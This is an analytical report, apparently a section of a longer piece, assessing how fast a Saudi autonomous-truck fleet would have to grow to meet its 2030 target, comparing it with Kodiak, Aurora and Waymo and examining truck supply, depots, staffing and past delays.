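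### Oilfields, ports and the Gulf

Kodiak's largest driverless fleet operates off the highway. Since December 2024, its system has driven trucks with nobody in the cab for Atlas Energy Solutions, which supplies sand to oil producers in the Permian Basin of Texas and New Mexico. The trucks run at low speed, and MarketBeat reports that they use private roads.

The fleet grew quickly at first. Kodiak AI (2025) reported ten trucks there at the end of September 2025, twice as many as three months earlier, and Kodiak AI (2026) reported 20 at the end of the year. The fleet reached 35 trucks by June 2026 but only 37 by September.

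Kodiak's trucks were also less busy than Humain's would need to be. Their total paid driverless hours rose from about 40,000 to 58,000 between June and September. For a fleet of 36, that is about 5.4 hours per truck per day, compared with the 20 hours that Al Majalla suggests for a Saudi truck. Part of the gap may come from waiting to load, or from how Kodiak counts paid hours.

Kodiak uses the same AI architecture in the oilfield and on the highway but prepares a separate safety case for each. It still had to prepare one for the highway despite nearly two years of running trucks with empty cabs in the Permian Basin. Applied Intuition should expect to need a separate safety case when it moves from quarries to Saudi highways.

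| Operator and place | Trucks | Record | Person in the cab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora, highways in Texas and beyond | 200 planned by end of 2026 | 708,000 km by June 2026 | Observer on the first fleet, nobody required on the trucks launched in July 2026 |
| Kodiak, Dallas–Houston highway | Driverless service not yet launched on 1 December 2026 | 5.6 million km since 2019 | Yes |
| Kodiak, private roads in the Permian Basin | 37 in September 2026 | About 58,000 paid hours | No |
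| Applied Intuition and Isuzu, Japanese public roads | Undisclosed | Daily cargo on a 450 km route | Safety driver |

The Gulf has less experience with autonomous trucks. Abu Dhabi began a truck pilot in a port zone in February 2026, and Saudi Arabia followed with a hydrogen truck in June. Performance in a port zone, like performance in a quarry, is weak evidence of how trucks will handle the road to Riyadh. A single hydrogen truck can't test the depots, repair crews and control rooms that a large fleet needs.

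In 2023 the Swedish company Einride, which makes electric trucks without cabs, agreed with the Emirati government to introduce 200 autonomous trucks over five years, alongside 2,000 electric ones. Humain wants at least ten times as many autonomous trucks in less time. Einride (2026) reported that its contracted annual recurring revenue grew by 76%, to $167 million, between June and November 2026. This figure measures signed business, including electric trucks with human drivers, so it is a poor guide to how many autonomous trucks are on the road.

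### How fast the Saudi fleet would have to double

Suppose Humain has ten autonomous trucks at work at the end of August 2027, a year after the announcement. To reach N trucks in t months, the fleet has to double every

t / log₂(N/10)

months. There are 40 months until the end of 2030 but only 28 until the start of that year.

| Fleet | Doublings needed | Months per doubling, deadline at end of 2030 | Months per doubling, deadline at start of 2030 |
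|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 7.6 | 5.2 | 3.7 |
| 5,000 | 9.0 | 4.5 | 3.1 |
| 9,000 | 9.8 | 4.1 | 2.9 |

A larger first batch would make the task easier. If Humain started with 50 trucks, it could double its fleet every 7.5 months and still have 2,000 by the end of 2030.

Waymo's robotaxi fleet is comparable in scale to the planned truck fleet. Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in October 2020 and had about 1,500 cars in May 2025 and 2,500 that November. The growth from May to November was fast enough to double the fleet every 8.1 months. The next table applies this growth rate and two of Kodiak's to a Saudi fleet that starts with ten trucks.

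| Observed growth | Months per doubling | Saudi trucks at end of 2030 | Saudi trucks at start of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kodiak's oilfield fleet, June 2025 to September 2026 | 5.2 | 2,100 | 420 |
| Waymo's robotaxis, May to November 2025 | 8.1 | 300 | 110 |
| Kodiak's oilfield fleet, December 2025 to September 2026 | 10.1 | 150 | 70 |

The first row matches the Saudi plan almost exactly, but it is the least reliable guide because growth from such a small fleet shouldn't be projected years ahead. Kodiak doubled its fleet twice in six months when that took only 15 more trucks, and the fleet didn't double again in the next nine months. Aurora's plan to go from ten trucks to 200 during 2026 would mean doubling every 2.8 months. If Humain kept up that pace until the end of 2030, it would have about 216,000 trucks, more than two-thirds the number of heavy vehicles in the kingdom.

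Waymo's rate is more informative because it comes from a fleet of thousands. A robotaxi company has some advantages over a truck operator, since its cars need less room to stop and no yard at each end of a trip. But Waymo had to prepare for many complicated city streets, while Humain could concentrate on one highway.

Steady doubling also leaves most deliveries until near the end. On the slowest path to 2,000 trucks, the final 1,000 would arrive in the last five months of 2030, at about 190 a month. Humain would do better to build up production early and then take deliveries at a constant rate.

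### Finding and fitting the trucks

The first bottleneck is finding a manufacturer that can supply trucks with backup brakes and steering. Aurora's history shows how much a developer depends on one. Its software was running on the highway in spring 2025, but after Paccar's request for observers, Aurora took about 14 months to put a fleet without them into service, and it had to use another manufacturer's truck.

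Humain and Applied Intuition have not yet named a manufacturer. They could still have ten trucks by August 2027 if they used a small batch of modified vehicles with safety drivers. But even with the later deadline, a manufacturer that signed up in early 2027 would have less than four years to add the backup systems, get the trucks certified and deliver them.

Someone then has to install the sensors and computers. Roush, an American engineering company, does this for Aurora and aims to reach a rate of 1,000 trucks a year, or about 83 a month, by the end of 2026, according to FleetOwner's *Aurora launches second-generation driverless trucks to expand autonomous freight* (2026). Because this target is a rate, Roush may have equipped fewer than 1,000 trucks by then.

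At Roush's target rate, 2,000 trucks would take two years:

- For a deadline at the end of 2030, a Saudi production line would have to reach this rate by the start of 2029.
- For a deadline at the start of 2030, it would have to do so by the start of 2028, only four months after the first ten trucks.

Building a fleet of 9,000 in the same two years would require 4,500 trucks a year, four and a half times Roush's target. Roush is also a partner of Kodiak, so Applied Intuition could not count on spare capacity there. It would probably need its own arrangement with a truck factory, which could install the equipment as it builds each vehicle.

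Roush's target also calls into question the claim that the Saudi network will be the world's largest. If Aurora ends 2026 with 200 trucks and adds 1,000 a year, it will have 4,200 by the end of 2030. Humain could then have 2,000 trucks on the road and still rank second, or lower if any Chinese fleet is also larger.

### Preparing the routes and depots

Aurora's experience suggests that the first route takes much longer than later ones. Six months after its launch, the company opened a route from Fort Worth to El Paso, which is roughly 600 miles (970 km), about as long as the road from Jeddah to Riyadh. It had ten routes by June 2026. Kodiak is still working on its first highway route after seven years.

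Humain might need only one route for 2,000 trucks. If each drove 20 hours a day between Jeddah and Riyadh, nearly 1,700 would set off in each direction every day, or one every 51 seconds. A divided highway can carry that traffic. Finding cargo for them would be harder, especially for the return trip to Jeddah, because Riyadh consumes far more than it sends back. With 9,000 trucks, one would pass every 11 seconds, and Humain would certainly need other routes.

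The yards would have to handle the same flow. If each truck spends 2.4 hours at each end, 2,000 trucks would occupy about 170 spaces in each city. If handovers took six hours, they would occupy about 335. If each space takes 250 square metres, including room to manoeuvre, 335 spaces would cover a little over 8 hectares. Land is therefore unlikely to limit the fleet, at least around Jeddah, which has plenty of logistics space. It will be harder to build the yards close enough to the highway and to have a trailer ready for every truck.

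Staff would also have to check every arriving truck and clean its sensors, about 3,400 times a day across both yards. At 15 minutes each, this would take about 105 eight-hour shifts a day. If each truck also needed a longer service every 50,000 km, a fleet of 2,000 would need more than 50 of these a day, and mechanics would have to recalibrate any sensor they moved. A large haulier could do all of this, but the companies would have to train the staff before the trucks arrived.

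Breakdowns on the road also require people. Drivers in the United States have to put out warning triangles or flares when a truck stops on the highway, which a truck with no one aboard can't do. Paxton describes this as a major obstacle to Aurora's rollout. Aurora's solution is to mount warning lights on the truck. Humain would need either Saudi approval for something similar or crews stationed close enough to place warnings by hand.

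Remote assistance would be the easiest part to expand. With one employee for every two trucks, as in the cost estimate, 2,000 trucks would need 1,000 people, and 9,000 would need 4,500. Better software would reduce the number of people needed. According to MarketBeat, Kodiak said its first ten driverless trucks in Texas did not require a remote monitor, although they ran on a private road, which has much less traffic.

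### Could Saudi Arabia grow faster?

Supporters of the plan can point to several Saudi advantages, including a state-backed buyer. Humain could order thousands of identical trucks at once, while American developers have to win over one haulier at a time. For instance, *Kodiak Lines Up Fleets for Driverless Trucking* (Heavy Duty Trucking, 2026) reported that Kodiak agreed in October 2026 to equip 75 trucks for the haulier DTL. In its first-quarter results, Aurora (2026) described Hirschbach as "planning for" 500 trucks, which is weaker than a firm order.

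However, the American fleets have stayed small even though they had enough customers. By February 2026 Aurora had already committed all its capacity through the third quarter. Kodiak had a customer of the kind Humain could be in Atlas, which made an initial commitment to 100 trucks and wanted them on its own routes. In late 2025 Kodiak was on track to deliver all of them by the end of 2026, according to Quartr's *Kodiak AI (KDK) Q3 2025 earnings summary*. With three months left in 2026, it had 37.

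Humain's buying power would help most with the truck maker, but only once Humain places an order. An order for 2,000 tractors at $185,000 each would be worth $370 million, excluding driving hardware. That is enough to interest a manufacturer that might not design a special version for an order of 50.

Central regulation is a weaker argument, because a cooperative regulator can prevent additional delay but can't complete the engineering for developers. A single national authority could approve a whole corridor, and the TGA has an official target to meet. But Texas has allowed driverless vehicles since 2017, eight years before Aurora launched there, and for most of that time the developers weren't ready to use that permission.

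The best reason to expect rapid growth is that the trucks would run on only a few routes. Every truck on the Jeddah highway would use the same map, rest areas and repair crews, and engineers could learn the road's hazards very well. This avoids much of the work of expanding across a country, but it does little to increase the supply of trucks.

Faster AI development could also help. Better models might learn from fewer examples of camels or sand drifts, and AI tools can speed up programming and the search for rare failures. Kodiak already uses its own simulation tool, BreakPoint, to find risks quickly. But in September 2026 Kodiak said its remaining work was mostly final engineering verification and validation, much of which involves real trucks on tracks and roads. Testing a fleet in extreme heat also has to wait for summer, and after August 2027 there are only two summers before the start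 of 2030 and three before its end.

### Missed targets and a late start

Applied Intuition has not reported any driverless operation on a public highway. Aurora, founded in 2017, took eight years to run trucks without drivers on public highways. Kodiak, founded in 2018, had ten trucks in 2020, all with safety drivers, and is still working towards its first driverless highway trip. Applied Intuition launched SDS in 2025. The company can learn from the others' mistakes and use better AI than they had at the start. But to run a driverless truck in Saudi Arabia in 2028, it would need less than half the time that Aurora took or that Kodiak has already spent.

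Paxton lists many companies that didn't get this far: Starsky Robotics and Locomation shut down, Embark's value collapsed before another company bought it, and TuSimple left the United States. Waymo and Uber both gave up on trucks despite having far more money than most start-ups, so money alone is not a reason to expect Humain to succeed.

Even Aurora, the leader, fell behind schedule. In its third-quarter 2022 results, Aurora (2022) planned to launch its trucking service by the end of 2024. Two years later it had moved the date to April 2025 and planned to start with a single truck, according to Quartr's *Aurora Innovation (AUR) Q3 2024 earnings summary*. It also planned to extend the service to Phoenix in 2025, but in late October of that year it had only just opened the route to El Paso. The launch was about four months late, a good result for such a difficult project, but the observer-free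 fleet came 19 months after the original launch date.

A similar delay would hurt the Saudi plan more because the plan has a fixed deadline. If Humain's first ten trucks arrived six months late, the fleet would have to double every 4.5 months to reach 2,000 by the end of 2030, or every 2.7 months if they arrived 19 months late. Humain could reduce this risk by adding trucks with safety drivers while engineers work on removing the drivers, if it had a manufacturer to build the trucks.
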